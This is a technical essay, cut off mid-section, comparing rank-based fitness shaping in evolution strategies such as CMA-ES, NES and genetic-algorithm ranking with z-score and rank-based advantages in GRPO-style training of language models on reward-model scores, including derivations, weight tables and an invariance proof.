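# Rank-based fitness shaping in evolution strategies and what it implies for ranking reward-model scores

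## Evolution strategies, reward models and the update they share

Evolution strategies are optimisation methods that draw a batch of random candidate solutions, give each one a score, called its fitness, and shift their sampling towards the candidates that scored well. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s for problems with many continuous variables. Engineers still use them for design and control problems where they can score any proposed solution but have no derivative to follow.

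The original evolution strategies used scores only to compare candidates, keeping the best of each batch and discarding the rest. Many later versions assign finer-grained weights but still base them only on rank. The best candidate gets a fixed weight, the runner-up a smaller one, and so on, however large the gaps between their scores. The usual reasons are that order-preserving changes to the scores then don't affect the search, a single extreme score cannot dominate an update, and step sizes stay stable.

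Developers of language models run a loop that looks similar. They sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model (a network trained on human or AI comparisons), and make the high-scoring responses more probable. Common methods rescale the scores but keep their relative sizes. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, February 2026) proposed keeping only the order of the scores. Whether the reasons for ranking in evolution strategies support that proposal depends on how similar the two loops are, and most of the similarity is in one formula.

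### One generation of an evolution strategy

The best-known member of the family is CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws candidates from its search distribution, a Gaussian with a mean $m$, a covariance matrix $C$ that sets its shape, and an overall step size $\sigma$. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes one generation for minimising a cost. The version below flips the sign, so higher fitness is better and rank 1 is the best candidate.

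1. Draw $n$ candidates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the Gaussian.
2. Compute the fitness $f(x_i)$ of each and sort them.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the better candidates, typically the top half or so, with the largest weight on the best.
4. Update $C$ from the steps that led from the old mean to the selected candidates. The cloud stretches along directions in which successful steps lay.
5. Adjust $\sigma$ by looking at the last several moves of the mean. If they mostly point the same way, their sum is longer than random selection would produce, and $\sigma$ grows. If they cancel out, it shrinks.

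In step 4, Hansen measures the selected steps from the old mean. He does this because measuring them from the new mean would shrink the spread in the direction of progress, and the search could stall before it reaches an optimum.

Simpler versions drop steps 4 and 5. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used a Gaussian with the same fixed width in every direction to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their algorithm adds noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to each copy of the network's parameters, runs an episode with each noisy copy, and moves the mean by a multiple of $\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_i F_i\,\varepsilon_i$, where $F_i$ is the total reward that copy $i$ collected. They apply a rank transformation to the $F_i$ before the update.

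### The score-function gradient

For a long time rules like these rested on intuition and experiment. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, complained that evolution strategies lacked a derivation from first principles, and supplied one by changing what the method optimises. Instead of the fitness of a single point, take the average fitness of the whole search distribution. Write $p_\theta$ for that distribution, with $\theta$ standing for its parameters (for a Gaussian, the mean and the covariance):

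$$J(\theta)=\int f(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx .$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the density, since the fitness of a given point does not depend on how likely the strategy was to draw it. So the derivative acts on $p_\theta$ alone. Because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, the result is again an average over the search distribution:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\int f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

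An average is something one can estimate by sampling:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i).$$

This is the score-function estimate, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. "Score" here means $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$, not fitness. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make candidate $x_i$ more probable. The estimate weights this vector by the candidate's fitness, so fitter candidates pull the distribution towards themselves more strongly. For an isotropic Gaussian with $x_i=m+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$, which gives the update of Salimans and colleagues.

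The formula does not use the derivative of $f$. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that the averaged objective $J$ is smooth and has a gradient even where the fitness function $f$ is discontinuous.

Subtracting a constant from every score $f(x_i)$ changes the noise in the update but not its expected value. This is because the vectors $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$ average to zero over the distribution, since the total probability is one for every $\theta$. Subtracting the mean score of the same sample instead multiplies the expected update by $1-1/n$, which keeps its direction.

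Raw fitness, then, is one possible multiplier. The general update is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i),$$

and someone has to choose the $w_i$. Wierstra and colleagues derive everything with $w_i=f(x_i)/n$ and then, in practice, swap in fixed weights that depend only on rank. They describe the choice of weights as a free parameter of the algorithm, and report that the exact shape mattered little in their experience so long as the weights followed the order of the candidates and ignored the raw values. The swap has a price in theory: with rank weights the sum no longer estimates the gradient of average fitness.

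Many evolution strategies also replace the plain gradient with the natural gradient, which is the plain gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, characterise the natural gradient as the steepest improvement for a given change in the distribution itself, so it does not depend on how the distribution is parameterised. Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective*, showed that a simplified CMA-ES without step-size control takes a natural-gradient step when rank weights replace $f(x_i)/n$.

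### Reward models and the group update

No formula scores a summary or a piece of advice, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $q$ has a score $r(q,y)$, and that

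$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

When two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either one. With a gap of 1, the annotator picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

The formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference, so the comparisons don't set a common zero across prompts. Within a prompt, though, a gap of 3 indicates a stronger preference than a gap of 1 if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the network has learned it well. A method that keeps only the order discards this information, and much of the case for ranking depends on how reliable the information is. Choi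 and colleagues think little is lost, because they believe reward models get the direction of a preference right far more reliably than its size.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$ over responses to a prompt. The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed that network. Its method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of $n$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each response the advantage

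$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)} .$$

This is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the response's reward lies above or below the group's average. Every token of the response gets the same advantage. The paper's runs used 64 responses per question, and it argues that comparing responses within a group suits reward models because they are trained on comparisons.

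The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts whose responses vary little in score. If a checker marks eight answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 2.6. Some later variants drop the division, but the textbook notes that a rare correct answer to a hard question, arguably the most useful answer in the batch, then counts for less.

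GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much an update can increase the objective by changing a response's probability. When the policy takes one step per batch of fresh samples, as in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, the rule doesn't affect the gradient. *OR Else* (2026) treats the advantage and the clipped loss as separate choices, so one can study the weights without settling on a loss.

The other ingredient is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and here it compares the policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

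$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}\right].$$

Training subtracts $\beta$ times this quantity from the objective to stop the policy from producing strange responses that the reward model scores too highly. PPO implementations usually include the penalty in each token's reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term (with $\beta=0.04$ in *DeepSeekMath*), so normalising or ranking the scores does not change the penalty.

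### Which weight should each sample get?

Leave out the clipping and a factor for response length, and the two updates are, side by side,

$$\text{evolution strategy:}\quad \Delta\theta\propto\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

$$\text{language model:}\quad \Delta\theta\propto\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)\;-\;\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

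with $w_i=A_i$ in GRPO. The loss in *C-GRPO* (2026), a variant with groups of varying size, has this compact form outright, and the paper identifies its gradient as a REINFORCE estimator. *DeepSeekMath* takes the idea further and describes several training methods by their "gradient coefficient", the number that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has a coefficient of 1 for every example. Fine-tuning on correct answers only has 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

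The pieces line up as follows.

| Evolution strategy | Language model training |
|---|---|
| candidate $x_i$ | response $y_i$ |
| population | group |
| search distribution $p_\theta$ | policy $\pi_\theta$ |
| fitness $f(x_i)$ | reward-model score $r_i$ |
| weight, or utility | advantage |

Suppose four samples score 6, 3, 2 and 1. They could be four candidates or four responses; the arithmetic is the same.

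| Weight | Score 6 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw score | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| score minus mean | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| z-score | 1.60 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| evenly spaced by rank | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

With raw scores, even the worst sample pulls the distribution towards itself, only less strongly than the others. Z-scores and ranks treat the sample that scored 3 differently. Its score equals the mean, so its z-score is zero and it has no pull, but its rank weight is positive because it came second.

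Researchers already use both rank and z-score weights in both settings. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) presents ranks and z-scores as alternative ways of shaping fitness. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies evolution strategies to language models, offers both in the same update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters with z-scores, omitting the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses z-scores, which gave higher mean rewards than unnormalised scores. Choi and colleagues used rank weights in GRPO.

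### Where the correspondence breaks

Evolution strategies usually perturb parameters, while language model training samples responses. In the formulas above, $p_\theta$ is typically a Gaussian over the weights of a network, and one candidate is a complete network; $\pi_\theta$ is a distribution over texts, and one sample is a single answer. This difference remains when both methods train the same model. Qiu and colleagues evaluate 30 perturbed copies of a language model per step, and each copy always picks its most probable next token, so all the variation comes from the parameters. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) ran that method and GRPO on the same four-billion-parameter model. They used z-scores in both and turned off the KL penalty, so the source of the randomness was one of the main remaining differences.

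An evolution strategy scores all candidates in a population on the same objective $f$. GRPO compares a small group of responses for each prompt in a batch. Each group has its own mean, standard deviation and highest-scoring response, but all groups update the same parameters. When an evolution strategy trains a language model, each perturbed copy of the model gets one total reward over a shared set of prompts.

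CMA-ES and its relatives also adapt the spread of their samples explicitly, through $C$ and $\sigma$, although Salimans and colleagues fixed $\sigma$ because they saw no benefit from adapting it. A language model's update has no separate parameter for spread. The same parameters determine what the model writes and how varied its responses are, so any change to them can alter both.

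## How the classical algorithms turn scores into rank weights

Evolution strategies compared candidates by their order from the start. Genetic algorithms, the other large family of evolutionary methods, began with raw scores and moved towards ranks in the 1980s. A genetic algorithm copies some members of its population as parents, then recombines and mutates the copies to make the next generation. Early versions often chose parents by fitness-proportional selection. With $n$ candidates of positive fitness $f_1,\dots,f_n$, each draw picks candidate $i$ with probability

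$$p_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j} f_j}.$$

The course slides *Evolutionary Computing* describe two problems with choosing parents in proportion to their scores. Early in a run, one candidate that scores far above the rest can take over the population. If seven of eight candidates score 1 and the eighth scores 20, the eighth fills about six of the next eight parent slots on average, and most of the variety is gone after one generation. Late in a run, the scores bunch together and selection barely favors the better candidates. With scores of 100 and 101, the better candidate is only 1% more likely to become a parent. Adding 100 to every score at the start has the same effect, although it doesn't change which candidates are better.

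### Ranking in genetic algorithms

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), credit Baker (1985) with introducing ranking to genetic algorithms. The procedure sorts the population by score, assigns a fixed number of copies to each rank, and draws parents in proportion to those numbers. The assignment is usually linear. If a fraction $x$ of the population is better than a given candidate, that candidate gets $c_0-2(c_0-1)x$ copies on average, where $c_0$ lies between 1 and 2 and sets the strength of selection. With $c_0=2$, the best candidate gets about two copies, the middle candidate gets one, and the worst gets almost none. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so if all the other candidates score 1, the best gets the same number of copies whether it scores 20 or 1.01.

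Goldberg and Deb worked out how fast the best candidate spreads when selection acts alone, without recombination or mutation. Let $P_t$ be the share of the population that copies of the best candidate hold in generation $t$, and $\bar f_t$ the average fitness. Then

$$\text{proportional: } P_{t+1}=\frac{f_{\text{best}}}{\bar f_t}\,P_t \qquad\qquad \text{linear ranking: } P_{t+1}=\big[c_0-(c_0-1)P_t\big]\,P_t .$$

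Under proportional selection, the growth factor shrinks towards 1 as the average score approaches the best score. Under ranking, it depends only on the best candidate's current share of the population. For 256 candidates with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas predict that the best candidate will fill all places but one after about 1,400 generations under proportional selection, and after 10 or 11 under ranking with $c_0=2$.

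That comparison is a little unfair to proportional selection, because practitioners also used it with scores raised to a power $c$, which divides the 1,400 by $c$. But they had to find a suitable $c$ for each problem, whereas $c_0$ means the same thing on every problem. A binary tournament, which draws two candidates at random and copies the better one, needs no sorting, and Goldberg and Deb showed that it matches linear ranking with $c_0=2$ on average.

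Darrell Whitley made the strongest early case for ranks in a 1989 paper on the GENITOR algorithm. He wrote in the subtitle that rank-based allocation of reproductive trials "is best". PyPop7's *GENetic ImplemenTOR (GENITOR)*, the documentation of a modern implementation, quotes one of its principles: "Selective pressure and population diversity should be controlled as directly as possible." Ollivier and colleagues cite Whitley's paper for the point that averages of raw fitness are unstable because extreme values can sway them.

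GENITOR produces one offspring at a time, picks its parents by linear ranking, and replaces the worst member of the population with it. Goldberg and Deb doubted that ranking explained GENITOR's good results, because always deleting the worst candidate is itself strong selection. In the time GENITOR takes to produce $n$ offspring, copies of the best candidate multiply by up to $e^{c_0}$. For $c_0=2$ this is a factor of 7.4, while ordinary linear ranking only doubles them. Goldberg and Deb expected any scheme with equal selection pressure to do as well, though they did not run the experiment. They also suspected that this pressure made GENITOR converge too early, and that Whitley had turned to large or multiple populations for this reason.

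Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues later reversed Whitley's subtitle in *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*. They argued that in algorithms that replace one candidate at a time, the worse-ranked candidates should get more chances to reproduce. They proved that even choosing parents uniformly at random takes exponential time, with high probability, to find both peaks of a standard two-peaked test function. Choosing to use ranks therefore leaves open how much each rank should count.

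### Truncation and the logarithmic weights of CMA-ES

In the update $\sum_i w_i\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i)$, a candidate's rank determines its weight. From here on, $w_i$ is the weight of the candidate with rank $i$. Unlike the number of copies that a rank determines in a genetic algorithm, this weight can be negative, which makes candidates like $x_i$ less probable. The classical schemes differ most in whether and how they use negative weights.

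Truncation selection, the oldest scheme in evolution strategies, leaves the option unused. It averages the best $\mu$ candidates and ignores the others:

$$w_i=\begin{cases}1/\mu & i\le\mu\\ 0 & i>\mu.\end{cases}$$

A candidate just inside the cut counts as much as the best one, and a candidate just outside counts for nothing.

CMA-ES smooths this out with logarithms. The default in Hansen's tutorial starts from the raw values

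$$w'_i=\ln\frac{n+1}{2}-\ln i ,$$

which are positive for the better half of the population and negative for the worse half. Dividing the positive values by their sum gives weights that add up to one, and these move the mean of the search distribution. The logarithm drops steeply at first and then flattens, so the gap between ranks 1 and 2 is much larger than the gap between ranks 7 and 8.

Steeper weights use fewer candidates in effect, even if all of the top half get something. Hansen measures this with the effective selection mass,

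$$\mu_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i^2},$$

where the sum runs over the $\mu$ positive weights. Averaging $\mu$ independent samples with equal weights divides their variance by $\mu$. With unequal weights it divides the variance by $\mu_{\text{eff}}$, which lies between 1 (all the weight on the best candidate) and $\mu$ (equal weights). Hansen recommends a value of roughly a quarter of the population size. He also calls plain linear weights over the top half, $w_i\propto\mu-i+1$, "simple and reasonable"; they give about three eighths.

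The worse half of the population affects the covariance matrix $C$ but not the mean. CMA-ES adds the outer products $yy^\top$ of good steps to $C$ and subtracts those of bad steps, which narrows the cloud of samples in the directions where bad candidates lay. Since $y$ and $-y$ have the same outer product, subtracting it requires assuming only that the line through the bad step is unpromising. A negative weight in the update of the mean would require the stronger assumption that the opposite of a bad step is a good one, which holds on a slope but fails near a peak, where both directions lead down.

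The default negative weights date from 2016 and are more complicated than the positive ones. The covariance update has two learning rates, $c_1$ for the recent path of the mean and $c_\mu$ for the steps of the current generation. Hansen scales the negative weights so that they normally sum to $-(1+c_1/c_\mu)$. Bad steps then remove as much variance, in expectation, as good steps add, so the old matrix needs no separate decay. Two upper limits on the size of this sum apply in unusual settings, and one of them keeps $C$ a valid covariance matrix. The algorithm also rescales each bad step to a standard length before subtracting it. Otherwise a single distant candidate would remove a lot of variance in one direction. Rank weights alone would not prevent this, because they limit the influence of a candidate's score but not of its position.

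Hansen describes the negative weights as a compromise between equal weights for the whole worse half and a mirror image of the positive weights. A mirror image would put very large negative weights on the last few candidates, while equal weights would not reflect differences near the middle of the order.

### Schemes that weight the whole population

Natural evolution strategies apply one set of weights to the mean and the covariance alike. Wierstra and colleagues call them utilities:

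$$u_i=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \ln(\tfrac n2+1)-\ln i\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\!\big(0,\ \ln(\tfrac n2+1)-\ln j\big)}-\frac1n .$$

The fraction closely resembles the positive CMA-ES weights. Subtracting $1/n$ makes the utilities sum to zero. Every candidate in the worse half gets $-1/n$, however low it ranks. The subtraction also makes the utilities of some candidates in the better half negative.

The 2011 text says that the absolute values of the utilities must sum to 1, so that changing the weights does not also change the learning rate, but the formula it gives does not generally meet this condition. The absolute values sum to 1 for a population of four, about 1.11 for eight, and about 1.21 in the limit of large populations. This is harmless in practice, since it acts like a learning rate some 10 to 20% higher than the nominal one. However, anyone comparing these utilities with another scheme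 at the same nominal learning rate should correct for it.

Centred linear ranks are simpler. They run in equal steps from $\tfrac12$ for the best candidate to $-\tfrac12$ for the worst:

$$w_i=\frac12-\frac{i-1}{n-1}.$$

Salimans and colleagues used this form in their code for training neural networks at scale, and it has become common for that purpose. It is symmetric, so the worst candidate repels the distribution as strongly as the best one attracts it.

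Dirk Arnold arrived at a different symmetric scheme in *Weighted Multirecombination Evolution Strategies* (2006) by asking which weights make the fastest progress on a spherical peak in many dimensions. The answer is the expected order statistics of a standard normal distribution:

$$w_i\propto e_i=\mathbb E\big[z_{(i)}\big],$$

where $z_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge z_{(n)}$ are $n$ sorted draws from that distribution. The reason is easiest to see on a uniform slope. There a candidate's rank depends only on how far it happens to lie in the uphill direction, and this distance, in units of $\sigma$, is a standard normal draw. The candidate with rank $i$ therefore lies $e_i$ uphill on average. A weighted sum of all the steps advances by $\sum_i w_ie_i$ on average, while in each of the other directions it wanders at random with variance $\sum_i w_i^2$. The ratio

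$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

compares progress with noise, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is largest when the weights are proportional to the $e_i$. These weights resemble linear ranks, with somewhat larger gaps at the two ends. The same reasoning relates them to z-scores, which matters for the size of the steps.

### Eight candidates under each scheme

The table uses a population of eight, the CMA-ES default for problems with four or five variables. The covariance column is for five variables, because the negative weights depend on the number of variables. Truncation keeps the best four. The progress row gives the ratio above as a fraction of its best possible value.

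| Rank | Truncation | CMA-ES, mean | CMA-ES, covariance | NES utilities | Centred linear | Normal order statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.369 | 0.500 | 1.424 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.156 | 0.357 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.032 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.057 | 0.071 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.149 | −0.125 | −0.071 | −0.153 |
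| 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.406 | −0.125 | −0.214 | −0.473 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.623 | −0.125 | −0.357 | −0.852 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.811 | −0.125 | −0.500 | −1.424 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 2.99 | 1.11 | 2.29 | 5.80 |
| Progress on a slope | 0.59 | 0.71 | – | 0.88 | 0.995 | 1 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because a learning rate can compensate for differences in overall scale between columns. In the update of the mean, CMA-ES puts 53% of its weight on the best candidate and has an effective selection mass of 2.6, compared with 4 for truncation. The NES utilities are negative from the fourth-best of eight candidates down.

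The covariance column looks dominated by failures, with the worst candidate carrying the largest weight of all. This is partly a feature of small problems. Hansen plots the default weights for several sizes, and with 100 variables and 17 candidates the sum is only −0.28. (For the case in the table his plot gives −0.95, where the printed formulas give −0.99.)

In the experience of Wierstra and colleagues, the exact shape of the rank weights matters little, and they mention that a linear function would do. The progress row largely supports this on a slope, where linear weights make half a percent less progress than the optimal ones. Even a crude scheme that gives +1 to each of the top four and −1 to each of the bottom four reaches 0.84, well above the 0.71 of CMA-ES's carefully graded positive weights. Whether the worse half counts at all matters much more here than the curve of the weights.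 But a slope is the most favourable case for negative weights, because as the search approaches a peak, the opposite of a bad step becomes less likely to be a good one.

### Ranks as estimates of quantiles

All of these schemes define weights for a finite sample. Ollivier and colleagues asked what they would be weights *of* if the sample were infinitely large. Their answer replaces a candidate's rank in the sample with its quantile under the whole search distribution. They minimise, so the inequalities below are reversed from theirs. For a candidate $x$ and the current distribution $p_\theta$, let

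$$q_{>}(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big(f(x')>f(x)\big),\qquad q_{\ge}(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big(f(x')\ge f(x)\big).$$

The first is the probability that a fresh draw beats $x$, and the second the probability that it beats or equals $x$. Without ties the two agree, and a value of 0.1 means that $x$ sits at the edge of the top tenth. The user then chooses a selection function $w$ on the interval from 0 to 1 that never increases, so that better quantiles never get less weight. The rewritten fitness is

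$$W_\theta(x)=\begin{cases} w\big(q_>(x)\big) & \text{if } q_>(x)=q_\ge(x),\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{q_\ge(x)-q_>(x)}\displaystyle\int_{q_>(x)}^{q_\ge(x)} w(q)\,dq & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since only comparisons between fitness values enter, an order-preserving transformation of $f$ leaves $W_\theta$ unchanged. The classical schemes then differ only in $w$, up to a constant factor:

| Scheme | Selection function $w(q)$ |
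|---|---|
| Truncation at a fraction $q_0$ | 1 for $q\le q_0$, otherwise 0 |
| CMA-ES, mean | $\max(0,-\ln 2q)$ |
| NES utilities | $2\max(0,-\ln 2q)-1$ |
| Centred linear ranks | $1-2q$ |
| Normal order statistics | $\Phi^{-1}(1-q)$, with $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function |

The match is exact at any population size for truncation and linear ranks, but only approximate for the other three, where it improves as the population grows.

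The algorithm takes a natural-gradient step to increase the average of $W$, keeping the function $W_{\theta_t}$ fixed at the current parameters $\theta_t$ while the gradient acts on the distribution. If $W$ changed with the distribution, the gradient would be zero. A random draw is equally likely to fall at any quantile of its own distribution, so the average of $W_\theta$ under $p_\theta$ always equals $\int_0^1 w(q)\,dq$, however good or bad the distribution is. Because $W$ rates candidates only relative to the current distribution, the algorithm recomputes the quantiles after each step, and candidates that once ranked near the top move toward the middle as the distribution improves.

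In practice nobody knows the true quantiles, so the algorithm estimates them from the sample. If $k_i$ candidates in the sample are strictly better than $x_i$, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w_i=\frac1n\,w\!\left(\frac{k_i+\tfrac12}{n}\right).$$

The best of eight candidates thus stands for the quantile $1/16$, the next for $3/16$, and so on down to $15/16$.

When several candidates have the same score, Ollivier and colleagues average $\hat w$ over all possible orders of the tied candidates. For example, under truncation at the top half, if the fourth and fifth of eight candidates tie, each gets half of a full weight. An ordinary sorting routine would give one of them the full weight and the other none, based only on their positions in memory.

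If all eight candidates tie, each gets the average weight. If the weights sum to zero, that average is zero and there is no update. Under the CMA-ES weights for the mean, each candidate gets $1/8$, so the mean moves to the centre of the random sample. When fitness is flat like this, Hansen advises stopping and reconsidering the objective function.

Ties are normal when scores take only two values, as with a checker that marks answers 1 or 0. Suppose $k$ of $n$ candidates score 1 and the rest score 0. Averaging the centred linear ranks over ties gives each candidate that scored 1 a weight of $\frac{n-k}{2(n-1)}$ and each that scored 0 a weight of $-\frac{k}{2(n-1)}$. Subtracting the mean score instead gives $\frac{n-k}{n}$ and $-\frac{k}{n}$. These weights differ from the rank weights only by a factor that depends on $n$, so for right-or-wrong scores, linear ranking with averaged ties is equivalent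 to subtracting the mean, up to scale. The choice between ranks and raw scores therefore matters only when scores take more than two values.

Ollivier and colleagues proved in their consistency theorem that, as $n$ grows, the update computed from $n$ samples converges with probability 1 to the update that uses the true quantiles. The ordinary law of large numbers is not enough to prove this, because it covers averages of terms that each depend on one sample, while here each candidate's weight depends on all the others and can jump when two candidates swap ranks. The theorem needs only mild regularity conditions and allows $w$ itself to have jumps, so it covers truncation.

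The theorem also gives an objective for the rank weights that natural evolution strategies and CMA-ES use in place of raw fitness. For large populations, these algorithms follow the gradient of the average of $W_{\theta_t}$, an objective that is redefined at every step.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the population must be for the approximation to be good, and Ollivier and colleagues presume that it would have to be larger than people typically use. With eight candidates, the estimates are rough. About one time in ten, all eight draws miss the top quarter of the distribution, and the best of them still receives the full weight for first place.

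## Invariance to order-preserving changes of the score

Eight ranks may estimate eight quantiles only roughly, but an order-preserving change of the scores leaves the ranks exactly the same at any population size. Hansen calls a search algorithm invariant when it behaves identically on a whole class of objective functions, and he recommends invariance as a basic design criterion. The mathematical property carries over to language models. It also seems the most natural reason to rank reward-model scores, because reward models learn from comparisons, but the argument that they need this invariance is weaker.

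### The property and its proof

Let $g$ be strictly increasing, so that $g(a)>g(b)$ whenever $a>b$. If an algorithm uses scores only to order the candidates, then a run on $f$ and a run on $g(f)$ with the same starting point and random seed visit exactly the same points.

The proof is by induction over generations. The algorithm's state is everything it carries from one generation to the next. For CMA-ES, this is the mean, the covariance matrix, the step size and a record of recent moves.

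1. Suppose both runs start a generation in the same state. They share a seed, so they draw the same candidates.
2. Because $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(f(x_i))>g(f(x_j))$ exactly when $f(x_i)>f(x_j)$, and tied candidates stay tied. Both runs therefore sort the candidates into the same order.
3. The same order gives the same rank weights, and the same weights on the same candidates give the same update. Both runs end the generation in the same state.

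Since the states agree at the start, they agree in every generation.

The proof also covers a language model trained with rank-based advantages, since the KL penalty doesn't depend on the scores. $g$ can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the method sorts each group separately. But an evolution strategy that trains a language model ranks total rewards over a set of prompts, so it is invariant to order-preserving changes to the totals but not to the individual scores. For example, if one copy of the model scores 3 and 0 on two prompts and another scores 1 and 1, the first copy ranks higher, with a total of 3 against 2. Taking cube roots of the individual scores reverses the ranking, because the first copy's total falls to about 1.44 while the second's stays at 2.

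Two conditions are easy to break in practice. First, $g$ must be strictly increasing. Capping all scores at 5 creates ties among the best candidates, and rounding can do the same. A sigmoid preserves order in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, it turns scores of 7 and 9 both into exactly 1. Second, no other part of the procedure can use the raw scores. For example, a rule that stops at a target score will stop the two runs at different times unless $g$ is also applied to the target.

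Ollivier and colleagues illustrate this invariance with $f$, $f^3$ and $f\times|f|^{-2/3}$, which is the real cube root of $f$. The table shows all three for four candidates that score 27, 8, 1 and −8.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 27 | 8 | 1 | −8 |
| cube | 19,683 | 512 | 1 | −512 |
| cube root | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| z-score of $f$ | 1.55 | 0.08 | −0.47 | −1.17 |
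| z-score of cube | 1.73 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| z-score of cube root | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| centred linear rank, all three | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

Z-scoring gives the second-best candidate a weight near zero under $f$, a negative weight after cubing $f$, and a positive weight after taking its cube root. Its rank-based weight is the same in all three cases.

A function, its cube and its cube root are quite different problems for an optimiser that follows derivatives. For example, $f(x)=-x^2$ peaks at zero and has a slope of 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 from the peak. At the same distance, the cube, $-x^6$, has a slope of 0.00006, so ordinary gradient ascent almost stalls. The cube root, $-|x|^{2/3}$, has a slope of 1.4 there, and the slope grows without limit closer to the peak, so gradient ascent overshoots. An evolution strategy with rank weights follows the same path on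 all three.

The practical benefit is that results on $f$, including failures, also hold for every $g(f)$. For example, CMA-ES needs as many evaluations on $g(f)$ as on $f$. Most of the other invariances of CMA-ES, such as invariance to stretching the axes of the search space, hold only if the user transforms the starting point and initial spread to match, but Hansen attaches no such condition to this one. Still, the results carry over only to functions that order all candidates identically, and a new problem rarely orders them exactly as a benchmark does.

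### Weaker and stronger invariances

Z-scores are invariant to a much smaller set of changes. If every score $r_i$ in a group becomes $ar_i+b$ with $a>0$, the group mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r+b$, the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, and

$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

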